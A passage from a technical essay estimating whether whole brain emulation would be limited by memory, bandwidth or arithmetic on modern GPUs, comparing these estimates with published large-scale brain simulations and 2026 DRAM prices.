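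The microscopist John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop, made a similar estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom include in their appendix. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses and an update every 10 milliseconds, which gave 256,000 terabytes per second. Supplying that bandwidth would take about 13,000 Rubins, while holding the 2.6 PB it implies would take about 9,000. Sandberg and Bostrom's main tables cover storage and processing but not bandwidth.

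Engineers usually express the bandwidth limit with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare AI chips:

achievable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × FLOP per byte read)

Dividing peak FLOP/s by bandwidth gives the critical intensity, the number of FLOP a job must do on each byte to keep the processor busy. For a Rubin this is about 208 at the 16-bit matrix rate and about 7 at the general 32-bit rate. A level 4 simulator that updates every synapse does 10 FLOP on eight bytes, or 1.25 per byte. Bandwidth therefore limits a Rubin running it to 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, under a fifth of its 32-bit rate and under 1% of its 16-bit rate.

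AI models show the same effect. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues timed language models on an Intel processor. GPT-2 took much longer than BERT-Base, although the two have nearly the same design and need about the same number of FLOP. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token (roughly a word) at a time and has to read its weights again for each. GPT-2 therefore does far fewer FLOP per byte loaded from memory, and the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

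### Updating only the synapses that receive a spike

A simulator doesn't have to access every synapse at every step. If neurons fire once a second on average and a step lasts a millisecond, only one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in any step. The other synapses' effect on their neurons is either zero or a smooth decay, which the simulator can compute later.

In an event-driven simulation, the program keeps a queue of spikes on their way and does the work for a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computing load by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. Sandberg and Bostrom reach a different conclusion, that time-driven and event-driven simulations are about equally fast. They use formulas by Brette and colleagues for the cost of one simulated second, with N neurons, p synapses per neuron, firing rate F and time step dt:

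time-driven: c₁ × N/dt + c₂ × F × N × p

event-driven: c₃ × F × N × p

Here c₁ is the cost of updating a neuron, c₂ the cost of passing on a spike, and c₃ the cost of handling an event, including the queue. With F = 1 per second, p = 10,000 and dt = 0.1 milliseconds, N/dt and F × N × p are both 10,000 N, so neither method has much advantage.

The estimates disagree because "time-driven" covers two kinds of program. The program in Brette's formula updates every neuron at every step but updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. The level 4 estimate and the time-based estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues are for a program that updates every synapse at every step, so its operations per second are proportional to N × p/dt. This exceeds F × N × p by a factor of 1/(F × dt), which is 1,000 for steps of a millisecond and 10,000 for steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A program can avoid this extra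 work by skipping idle synapses, whether or not it updates its neurons at fixed time steps.

At level 4, 10¹⁵ synapses each receiving one spike a second need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 10 FLOP per spike. Updating 10¹¹ neurons a thousand times a second at 10 FLOP each adds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The total is about a thousandth of the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s needed to update everything, and 85 Rubins could supply it at the general 32-bit rate.

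The bandwidth needed also falls, though by less than it first appears. Reading eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ spike arrivals takes 8 PB per second, or about 420 Rubins. But the 10,000 synapses of one neuron are spread over about 28,000 GPUs, so if the placement is random, a spike usually reaches only one synapse on each GPU it is sent to. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives 32 bytes as the smallest amount that HBM delivers per read. Fetching an eight-byte record therefore moves 32 bytes, and writing back a changed value moves 32 more. The total is 64 PB per second, or about 3,300 Rubins.

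Event-driven updating doesn't reduce the memory capacity the emulation needs. Any neuron may fire in the next millisecond, and which one can't be predicted, so the simulator has to keep every synapse's record in memory even though the average record is used only about once a second. The emulation still needs about 28,000 Rubins to hold 8 PB, eight times as many as it needs for bandwidth and more than 300 times as many as for arithmetic. Level 4 is therefore clearly limited by memory capacity if the program skips idle synapses, even at the general 32-bit rate.

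This result depends on the average firing rate. With isolated 32-byte reads and writes, bandwidth would overtake memory capacity as the limiting factor at about eight spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith assumes 0.1 to 1 spike per second, well below that threshold. Some older estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix use 10, 40 or 100, and at those rates bandwidth would be the limit unless the program grouped its reads.

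### Detailed neurons and the point where arithmetic takes over

Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are harder to simulate with event-driven updates because their voltages and ion channels change continuously. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore use a mixed approach in the more complex of their two scenarios, which has five compartments per neuron. They update the neurons at regular time steps and the synapses only when events occur, and the total still falls by several orders of magnitude. They also warn that managing the event queue can cancel out this reduction in a large, densely connected network with many spikes, and that few GPU-based simulators support event-driven updates.

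At 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, the neurons in that scenario need 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 4,000 Rubins at the general 32-bit rate. Their state is only 7 TB, but reading and rewriting it 10,000 times a second takes about 140 PB per second, or 7,200 Rubins. Holding 2.7 PB of synapses and neurons takes 9,400 Rubins. These three GPU counts are close together, so a Rubin is fairly well balanced for this model. A forecaster who used the 16-bit matrix rate would still expect about 130 GPUs.

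Each additional compartment per neuron needs about 800 more Rubins for arithmetic but only about 12 more for memory, assuming ten four-byte variables per compartment. If synapses that can learn take up 5.4 PB, the memory of about 19,000 Rubins, arithmetic needs more Rubins than memory does above about 24 compartments per neuron. At 500 compartments, the middle count for level 5, arithmetic needs about 400,000 Rubins and memory about 25,000. At the 16-bit matrix rate, arithmetic would not overtake memory until about 1,350 compartments.

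Bandwidth would overtake memory sooner, at between 5 and 13 compartments, if the processor had to fetch and rewrite each compartment's state at every step. Programs can avoid most of this traffic because spikes usually take about a millisecond to travel between neurons. A processor can therefore keep one neuron's state on the chip, advance it by ten steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and only then check for incoming spikes.

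A "level 5" emulation can therefore be memory-bound, with a handful of compartments per neuron, or compute-bound, with hundreds. Neuroscientists would have to determine how many compartments a faithful emulation needs.

### How running speed moves the boundary

All of these figures assume real time. If an emulation runs at s times the speed of a brain, its arithmetic and bandwidth are multiplied by s and its memory is unchanged:

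processors = max(s × arithmetic, memory, s × bandwidth)

where each term is the number of processors that resource needs in real time. Arithmetic and memory need equal numbers of processors when s equals the emulation's bytes per FLOP/s divided by the machine's. Any emulation that runs more slowly than this is memory-bound.

With the printed level 4 figures on H100s, memory capacity sets the cost at speeds below 100 times real time. With the corrected level 5 figures, it does so below about a tenth of real time. A level 5 emulation running at a hundredth of real time would therefore be limited by memory capacity, and slowing it further would not make it cheaper.

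The economist Robin Hanson used this argument to estimate how slowly the slowest emulations would run, as Katja Grace explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015), a post for the research group AI Impacts. Halving the speed nearly halves the bill while computing makes up most of the cost, so it will often be worth it, but it saves very little once memory makes up most of the cost. Hanson therefore expected the slowest emulations to run at about the speed where computing and memory cost the same.

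Hanson's middle estimate of that speed was a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth. It is very far from the results for levels 4 and 5. On H100s, the boundary calculated from the 2008 figures is one eighty-thousandth of human speed for level 9 and less than a trillionth for level 10, so his middle estimate would fall between the two.

Part of the difference may come from the price of storage. Grace mentions hard disk prices as well as memory prices. At a ten-billionth of human speed, one millisecond of brain time lasts about four months, which is long enough to read the emulation's whole state from disk. An emulation that slow doesn't need fast memory, so its storage costs much less than the HBM in the tables here. A buyer who wants to talk with an emulation can't save money this way.

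Hanson's argument also works in the other direction. The buyer of a memory-bound emulation already has more arithmetic capacity than the emulation uses, and can run it faster at no extra hardware cost until another resource runs out. The 28,000 Rubins that hold an event-driven level 4 emulation could run it at about eight times real time before bandwidth became the limit. A forecast based only on FLOPs would make that speed eight times as expensive as real time.

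Hanson assumed that the prices of computing and memory would keep falling at similar rates, so the emulation speed at which they cost the same would stay roughly constant. If memory gets cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, that speed rises every year, and some compute-bound emulations become memory-bound without any change in the model.

### Whether emulations are storage-dominated

In a footnote about heat, Sandberg and Bostrom note that closely packed processors are hard to cool and that a machine made up mostly of memory would have less of a problem. But they expected emulations to update most of their state variables at every time step, which would make them "unlikely to be storage-dominated". Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains.

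The footnote is right about neurons divided into many compartments, whose voltages and ion channels change constantly. It doesn't hold for synapses that are updated only when spikes arrive, which make up nearly all of the state at level 4. Even if a level 4 simulator did update everything, bandwidth would determine the cost, as the figure of 417,000 Rubins shows. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem elsewhere in the same report. In their data, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve tenfold. They concluded that emulations might have to run on many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones.

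The other half of the 2025 claim concerns the interconnect, which adds a fourth term to the test. If each neuron's 10,000 synapses are again on different GPUs, chosen at random, every spike requires 10,000 messages. At one spike per second and eight bytes per message, 10¹¹ neurons send 8 PB per second, or about 0.29 terabytes per second to each of 28,000 Rubins. NVIDIA lists a network bandwidth of 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, so each GPU can receive only about half of that. The network would be too slow even without the overhead of handling so many small messages.

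Communication would be less demanding for a real brain, because its neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. If the programmer puts neighbouring neurons on the same GPU, one message can serve many synapses, and GPUs in the same rack can use much faster links of 3 terabytes per second each. How much this helps depends on the wiring, which nobody has mapped for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found interconnect bandwidth to be a key bottleneck for spiking networks, and a 2020 analysis that found memory bandwidth and interconnect latency (the delay before a message arrives) to be key bottlenecks for everything from point neurons to multi-compartment models. Those results support the claim about communication more directly than the claim about capacity, which rests on counts like the ones above.

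### How machines have changed

Whether an emulation is memory-bound also depends on the machine, and machines have changed a great deal. The Earth Simulator and El Capitan supercomputers fall on opposite sides of level 4's ratio of 0.008.

| Machine | Precision | Bytes per FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator (2004) | 64-bit | 0.24 |
| El Capitan (2024) | 64-bit | 0.003 |
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit, matrices | 0.00008 |
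| Rubin (2026) | 16-bit, matrices | 0.00007 |
| Rubin (2026) | 32-bit, general | 0.002 |
| Rubin (2026) | 64-bit, general | 0.009 |

On the printed figures, a level 4 emulation would have taken about 24,000 Earth Simulators for arithmetic and 800 for memory. It would take about 0.6 of an El Capitan for arithmetic and 1.5 for memory. If the ratio of memory to arithmetic speed fell at a steady rate between the two machines, it passed level 4's requirement of 0.008 bytes per FLOPS in about 2020. A 2008 forecast that treated level 4 as a problem of processing power was therefore correct for the computers of the time.

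Brain simulations sometimes run on machines with more memory per FLOP/s than an H100. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) used a cluster of 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB each. Together they had 224 TB of memory and a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 0.0015 bytes per FLOP/s. That is almost 20 times the H100's ratio but about a fifth of level 4's.

Gholami and colleagues measured the memory wall by fitting trends to server hardware. They found that peak FLOP/s grew threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. Over 20 years, FLOP/s grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth about 30-fold. Ma and Patterson report a smaller gap for NVIDIA's GPUs, whose 64-bit FLOP/s grew 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold between 2012 and 2022.

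The most recent chips depart from the trend. In the four years from the H100 to the Rubin, 16-bit FLOP/s rose 4-fold, memory capacity 3.6-fold and bandwidth 5.7-fold. On the fitted trends, FLOP/s would have risen 9-fold and bandwidth 2.6-fold. NVIDIA put much of the added arithmetic capacity into 8-bit and 4-bit operations, which suit AI models but are too coarse for most simulation. General 32-bit arithmetic only about doubled and general 64-bit arithmetic hardly changed, so memory has stopped falling behind the kind of arithmetic that an emulation uses, at least for now.

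How quickly the boundary moves up the levels depends on which of these trends continues. Gholami and colleagues find that the memory of a single GPU has doubled every two years. If that continues and FLOP/s keep tripling in the same time, a GPU's bytes per FLOP/s will fall by a third every two years. The corrected level 5 estimate, which is now compute-bound by a factor of nine at the Rubin's 16-bit rate, would then become memory-bound in about 11 years. If bytes per FLOP/s instead fall at the pace seen between the H100 and the Rubin, it would take about 80 years.

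## Checking the estimates against brain simulations that have been run

Research groups have already run spiking networks with as many neurons as a human brain, so the byte counts and the claim that memory determines the cost can be checked against the machines they used. Each network had to fit in its machine's memory, so dividing that memory by the number of synapses gives an upper bound on the memory used per synapse, including its share of the neurons' state and the message buffers. The true figure may be lower, since some of the memory may have been unused.

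### The Fudan group's model

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built at Fudan University in Shanghai, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and updates them once per simulated millisecond. It ran on the 14,012-GPU cluster described earlier, which has 224 TB of GPU memory. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds at an average firing rate of 7 spikes per second per neuron, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30.

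This works out at 4.7 bytes per synapse, a little over half of the eight bytes needed to store an address and a strength in the lowest count for level 4. Much of the gap comes from how the group counts synapses. Neurons in the model's cortex receive 1,000 connections on average, and those in its cerebellum receive 100, for a total of 23.9 trillion connections. This is half of the group's count of 47.8 trillion. Each connection has two weights, one for a fast type of receptor and one for a slow type, so the group probably counted weights. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, the group's fuller account from 2024, fits this reading. It gives 49.52 trillion parameters, which is 47.8 trillion weights plus 20 parameters for each of 86 billion neurons.

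The GPUs' memory allows at most 9.4 bytes per connection. That agrees well with the lowest count, but the published data format exceeds it. The 2024 account lists 18 bytes per connection: four each for the numbers of the sending and receiving neurons, two for the sending neuron's GPU, and eight for the two weights. At that size, the connections would need 430 TB, almost twice the GPUs' memory. Lu and colleagues describe a table with one row per receiving neuron, so that neuron's number needn't be stored, but the remaining 14 bytes per connection would still take 334 TB.

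The group may have stored the weights at lower precision, or kept part of the table in the 448 TB of ordinary memory on the same nodes. A smaller test by Lu and colleagues suggests that each connection took little memory. They ran 15 billion neurons with 100 inputs each on 1,000 GPUs, which leaves at most 10.7 bytes per connection. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) lists the Fudan model among simulations that do not store information about individual synapses. If that is right, neither 4.7 nor 9.4 bytes is the size of a stored synapse. The smallest figure from these runs is therefore the least certain.

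Both accounts also give a limit of 61.3 million neurons per GPU. Spreading 86 billion neurons over 14,012 GPUs gives an average of 6.1 million, so the decimal point in that limit is probably misplaced.

The model fits in 224 TB mainly because its neurons average only about 280 connections each, compared with about 2,000 in a real brain. The group also left out synaptic delays (the time a spike takes to reach each target) and any change in the weights through learning. The program stores fading currents per neuron instead of per synapse, as in the simplest models described earlier, so a synapse has no changing state of its own.

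*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* attributes the low number of synapses to limited memory and communication bandwidth, and the number of neurons that each GPU can hold to GPU memory size. In the group's tests, ten times as many synapses needed about nine times as much hardware. If the full model scaled the same way, it would need about 2 PB for 239 trillion connections, or 8.4 bytes each. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would take 1.4 PB, the same as the low count for level 4.

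The 2024 account gives the same network size, machine and speeds as the 2023 one, so it doesn't change these conclusions. A 2026 review by researchers at Fudan and the University of Warwick is about how much of a living brain anyone can measure, not about a larger run.

### Older runs on supercomputers

Before GPUs took over, the largest brain simulations ran on supercomputers with ordinary processors. Lu and colleagues list several, including IBM's 2009 model of a cat's cortex, which had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. It ran on 147,456 processors with 144 TB of memory, or at most 16 bytes per synapse. The simulation was about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing rate.

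In 2014, Kunkel and colleagues simulated 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. Simulating one second of activity took 2,481 seconds, or about 41 minutes. The nodes had 16 GB of memory each, or about 1,330 TB in total, so each synapse could have used at most about 120 bytes. That is many times more than a synapse's address and strength require.

At this scale, bookkeeping can use up a node's memory. When a spike arrives at a node, the program has to look up which local neurons it affects. The simplest way is an index with one entry for every neuron in the network. At eight bytes per entry, 1.86 billion neurons would need 15 GB on every node, almost all of its 16 GB. Most of these entries would be empty, because a neuron with 6,000 synapses can have targets on at most 7% of the nodes. Kunkel and colleagues worked on data structures that use very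 little memory for the empty entries.

Five years later, Igarashi and colleagues fitted 24.5 trillion synapses onto 63,504 nodes of the same computer, using no more than 41 bytes per synapse. Simulating one second of activity took 322 seconds. Because the hardware was the same, the threefold reduction in memory per synapse reflects different software and a different network.

Cremonesi and colleagues also studied this older generation of machines in their 2020 analysis, where they identified memory bandwidth and interconnect latency as bottlenecks.

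### Runs of 2025 and 2026

Golosio and colleagues work on NEST GPU, a simulator that does store every synapse individually. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs with 64 GB each. The neurons were simple point neurons with 11,250 inputs each, close to the average in the human cortex. The GPUs had 65.5 TB of memory in total, or 25 bytes per synapse. The same program can fit a model of the macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, onto eight of these GPUs, or 21 bytes per synapse. That model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs.

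Golosio and colleagues report that, in very large networks, a GPU's peak memory use depends mostly on how many connections it holds. Neuron parameters and other data add a negligible amount, consistent with the earlier count. But the peak includes temporary buffers used while building the network. A running network needs less memory, so the ceilings of 21 and 25 bytes are somewhat too high. Golosio and colleagues also project that NEST GPU could reach 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European exascale computer (one that performs at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), but they have not run a network that large.

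In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest run, which they carried out on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each synapse had its own delay, but synaptic strengths were fixed. The run used 18,432 nodes, each with 64 GB of HBM and 512 GB of ordinary DRAM, for a total of 10.6 PB of memory.

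That machine was much larger than the network needed. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to hold the whole brain, which together have 2.65 PB of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. They also ran a quarter of the brain on 576 nodes. If that quarter had 25 trillion synapses, each took up at most 13 bytes. These upper limits are hard to compare with the others because the program can regenerate synapses from random seeds instead of storing them, and Feng and colleagues do not say which method determined the minimum number of nodes.

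They measure speed in arithmetic operations per second instead of as a slowdown against real time. The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak of the nodes it used. They list the memory that synapses occupy and the irregular traffic between nodes among its limits. They also describe delivering spikes to synapses as memory-bound, by which they mean that the processor spends its time waiting for memory, not that memory capacity has run out.

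A detailed model of the mouse cortex had the opposite problem. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how Kuriyama and colleagues simulated 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer. According to Feng and colleagues, the run used 145,728 nodes, so each node handled about 62 neurons and 180,000 synapses. Even at a kilobyte per synapse, that is only 180 MB per node, so memory capacity can't have been the reason for using so many. This agrees with the earlier result that arithmetic determines the cost once neurons have many compartments. At 62 neurons per node, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need about 260 million nodes.

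Intel's Hala Point is a neuromorphic computer, whose chips keep synapse data next to the circuits that process it. This design still needs memory to store the synapses. Intel gives the machine's capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 111 synapses per neuron. Matching a human brain's neurons would take 75 such machines, while matching 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300.

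### Bytes per synapse across the runs

All the networks in the table use simple point neurons. Each figure in the last column is an upper limit, and the figures for the two human-scale runs are also uncertain for the reasons given above.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Memory (TB) | Bytes per synapse, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 144 | 16 |
| Kunkel, K computer, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 1,330 | 120 |
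| Igarashi, K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 1,020 | 41 |
| Fudan, counted by weights, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 224 | 4.7 |
| Fudan, counted by connections, 2023 | 86 billion | 23.9 trillion | 224 | 9.4 |
| NEST GPU, macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 0.51 | 21 |
| NEST GPU, random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 65.5 | 25 |
| CerebroSim, smallest machine that held it, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 2,650 | 27 |

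NEST GPU is the best guide to what a general-purpose simulator needs, because it certainly stores each synapse. It uses 21 to 25 bytes per synapse, about three times the eight bytes in the low count, although its synapses do no more than the low count assumes. At 25 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses with fixed strengths would take 4.3 PB, compared with the low count's 1.4 PB. The Fudan figures suggest that a program written for one network can get much closer to the low count.

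The middle count of 5.4 PB allows 32 bytes per synapse, to cover learning. Neither human-scale run included learning, so nobody has tested that allowance at full size. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they think the biological evidence is too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain. NEST GPU uses 17 more bytes per synapse than the low count allows. If those were needed on top of the 32, the total would be about 8 PB. That is a guess, because some of the extra bytes are temporary buffers and a careful programmer could remove others.

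The earlier count also omits the delay of each synapse. In CerebroSim, delays between processes range from 1 to 354 time steps, too many values for a single byte. Storing a two-byte delay for each of 170 trillion synapses would add 0.34 PB, about a quarter of the low count and 6% of the middle one.

### Why the runs were slower than real time

The three-way test implies that a machine just large enough to hold a level 4 network should have arithmetic and bandwidth to spare. This held for arithmetic in the Fudan run. Lu and colleagues measured the arithmetic speed of each stage of the calculation, and the fastest stage reached 0.15 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, less than 2% of the peak. The simulation still ran 65 times slower than real time.

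Memory bandwidth doesn't seem to explain the delay. At 7 spikes per second, 23.9 trillion connections receive 1.7 × 10¹⁴ spikes in a second of brain activity. If each arrival reads 32 bytes and writes 32 bytes, the total is about 11 PB. The GPUs together could move about that much in one second, but the simulation took 65 seconds.

Communication is the most likely cause. In the Fudan program, all the GPUs must finish one step before any can start the next, so the others have to wait for the busiest one. The messages are also very small. Feng and colleagues found that the average spike message in their simulation is 357 bytes, while network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. They estimate that sending such messages one at a time would use only 4.4% of a link's bandwidth. By bundling messages and sending some of them early, while a spike would still be travelling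 in a real brain, they raised the program's performance by 59% to 262% over standard methods.

According to Lu and colleagues, a simulated cat cerebellum with 1 billion neurons ran in real time on 1,280 processors in 2019. The cerebellum is an easy case because its neurons average only about 85 synapses each.

These results make the earlier estimate that 28,000 Rubins could run a level 4 emulation at eight times real time look optimistic, because it assumed that the network between GPUs would keep up. When Feng and colleagues went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, their whole-brain simulation sped up almost in proportion, with 94% efficiency. But when they simulated only half of the brain on 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71%, because the calculation finished before the communication did. Even with perfect scaling, the Fudan program would have needed about 910,000 of its GPUs to run in real time.

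A buyer who pays only for enough memory may therefore get an emulation that runs tens of times slower than real time, and reaching real time could cost more than estimates based on memory alone. Faster links and better software would reduce the slowdown, but nobody has yet demonstrated a human-scale network running in real time.

### Random wiring

None of these runs reproduces a particular person's wiring. The Fudan group came closest, using MRI scans of its senior author. It divided the brain into 23,863 cubes, each 3 millimetres across, and estimated from the scans how strongly each cube connects to the others. A cube of cortex has about 830,000 model neurons. Within these constraints, the program picks each neuron's inputs at random and draws their weights from a uniform distribution. The layout of the cortical layers comes from studies of cats.

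The group then adjusted the model until its activity matched the scans, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. They did the fitting on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and a much larger network with parameters drawn from the same distributions produced very similar signals. Matching the scans is therefore a weak test of the wiring, and it can't show whether individual synapses are in the right places.

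Random wiring also makes a network easier to store and build. In NEST GPU, the sending and receiving processors start from the same random seed, so both can work out which neurons are connected without exchanging messages. This works because a short rule generates the whole network. An emulation of a particular person would instead have to load each measured connection, and Golosio and colleagues leave loading complete wiring diagrams from files to future work.

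Real wiring also has some advantages, because many of its connections are local. Golosio and colleagues expect realistic wiring to run faster than fully random wiring if it is mapped well onto the hardware. How much memory it would save is unknown, because no one has the data to test it on a human brain. The Warwick and Fudan researchers consider a full map of a human brain's synapses far beyond what is now technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's summary of their review, *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*.

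## Choosing a memory type and finding its price

Converting a byte count into dollars requires choosing a type of memory fast enough for the simulation and finding its price in petabyte quantities. For the 8 PB in Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 estimate, the resulting cost ranges from about $130 million to $3 billion.

### Whether ordinary DRAM is fast enough

Memory types differ in how long a processor takes to read everything they hold. Ma and Patterson compare a 64 GB module of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM, with a 48 GB stack of HBM4, the generation of HBM in the Rubin. The DDR5 module delivers 51 GB per second, so reading all of it takes 1.25 seconds. The HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 GB per second, so reading all of it takes 0.03 seconds.

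DDR5 is too slow to simulate a whole brain in real time, even at one spike per second per neuron, because the simulator has to read records scattered across memory. It would almost keep up if the simulator could read the records in the order it stored them. DDR5 delivers at least 64 bytes per read, twice as many as HBM, so fetching an eight-byte record and writing it back moves 128 bytes. For 10¹⁵ synapses that comes to 128 PB per second, but the 125,000 modules that hold the 8 PB of records supply only 6.4 PB per second.

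The highest speed that a type of memory allows, as a multiple of real time, is

speed = (bandwidth ÷ capacity) × bytes stored per synapse ÷ (firing rate × bytes moved per spike arrival)

The table assumes one spike per second and a simulator that fetches and rewrites each record separately. LPDDR5 is the low-power DRAM that phones use.

| Memory | Time to read it all | Top speed, 8-byte records | Top speed, 32-byte records |
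|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 module, 64 GB | 1.25 s | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| LPDDR5 module, 16 GB | 0.3 s | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| HBM4 stack, 48 GB | 0.03 s | 4 | 17 |

The Rubin's HBM4 has about twice the bandwidth per gigabyte of the stack in this comparison, which is why the earlier estimate for Rubins was eight times real time. Ordinary DRAM does better with longer records because it wastes less of each 64-byte read. The firing rate matters just as much. At 0.1 spikes per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, every speed in the table is ten times higher, and DDR5 reaches real time with 32-byte records but not with eight-byte ones.

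Ordinary DRAM is therefore fast enough for a level 4 emulation that only needs to run at a twentieth to a fifth of the speed of a brain. An emulation that has to hold a conversation needs HBM, unless its software can fetch many useful synapses in each read. The membrane voltages of multi-compartment neurons change thousands of times a second, so they need HBM or on-chip memory at almost any useful emulation speed.

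### Contract, spot and retail prices

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. They sell most of it under contract to cloud companies and to makers of computers, phones and memory modules. The two sides negotiate the contract price every month or quarter, according to *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. On the spot market, traders buy and sell smaller lots of chips at prices that change daily. Retail prices are what shops charge for finished modules.

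Contract and spot prices can move in opposite directions. In November 2026, suppliers were cutting spot prices to clear their stock, especially of the older DDR4, while buyers waited for further cuts (서, *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*, 2026). The contract price of DDR5 had set a record in October for the tenth month in a row.

The largest buyers often have long-term agreements as well. *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) describes agreements that cap the price of server DRAM. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) reports that by December such caps were slowing the rise in contract prices. A cloud company with a cap may pay less than the reported contract price. Someone buying 8 PB for a single emulation would probably not get a cap, because the order would come to a few hundred million dollars. Nvidia alone had $390 billion of supply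 commitments at the end of October, and most of their recent growth came from multi-year memory purchases.

The best-known long-run series is John McCallum's dataset of retail prices from 1957 to 2024. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues it with the price of the cheapest new consumer module on Amazon each month. The series is public and spans decades, so it suits the study of trends, but its prices can be far from what a buyer of petabytes pays.

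One reason is that it records the cheapest listing of the month, which may cover only a few modules, while 8 PB would take 250,000 kits of 32 GB each.

Consumer modules are also the wrong product because a server has a limited number of memory slots. With 24 slots per server, 8 PB would fill about 21,000 servers using 16 GB modules, or 5,200 using 64 GB modules. The denser modules cost more per gigabyte. In Tokyo shops in November 2026, a kit of two 64 GB modules cost ¥550,000, or about ¥4,300 per gigabyte, while a kit of two 16 GB modules cost about ¥60,000, or about ¥1,900 per gigabyte (佐藤, 2026, *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少*).

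Servers also use registered modules, which have an extra chip that lets one processor drive many modules, and which usually store error-correcting codes. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found a reseller asking $23,811 for 512 GB of registered memory that once cost $4,200. That is about $47 per gigabyte, more than twice the $20 to $22 per gigabyte they report for a 64 GB consumer kit.

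Retail prices can also lag behind contract prices, because shops sell stock that they bought months earlier. This seems to have happened in 2026. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32 GB kit of DDR5 averaged about $675, or $21 per gigabyte, in the United States in late November. The chips alone cost $26 per gigabyte under contract, although a finished module normally costs more than the chips on it.

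### What ordinary DRAM cost in late 2026

The most widely reported price is for DDR4. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip averaged $27.50 in October, up from $26 in September (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Eight gigabits make one gigabyte, so the price per gigabyte is also $27.50.

DDR4 is a poor basis for pricing a new machine because manufacturers are moving production away from it and the remaining buyers are competing for less supply. For DDR5, 东方财富网 reports an October contract price of about $52 per chip. The article describes the product as 16 GB, but a single DDR5 chip of this class holds 16 gigabits, or 2 GB, so the price is about $26 per gigabyte. If the chip held 16 GB, the price would be about $3.25 per gigabyte, less than a sixth of the retail price at the time.

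DDR5 was therefore 6% cheaper than DDR4, although it is newer and faster. The difference is small, so a projection that used the DDR4 price would not be far off for this month.

The $26 covers only the memory chips. A DDR5 server module has an eighth to a quarter more of them than its stated capacity requires, because the extra chips store error-correcting codes. That raises the cost to $29 to $33 per gigabyte, not counting assembly or the register chip on a registered module.

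| Price | Date in 2026 | Dollars per GB |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 chip, monthly average | October | 27.50 |
| DDR5 chip, contract | October | 26 |
| DDR5 server module, estimated from the chip price | October | 29–33 |
| DDR5 consumer kit, 32 GB, retail average | November | 21 |
| Registered server-type memory, 512 GB, reseller | September | 47 |

The server module estimate is the best guide to what a buyer of ordinary DRAM would pay without a price cap. The reseller's price is high partly because few sellers offer such modules in small quantities.

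### Why HBM costs more to make

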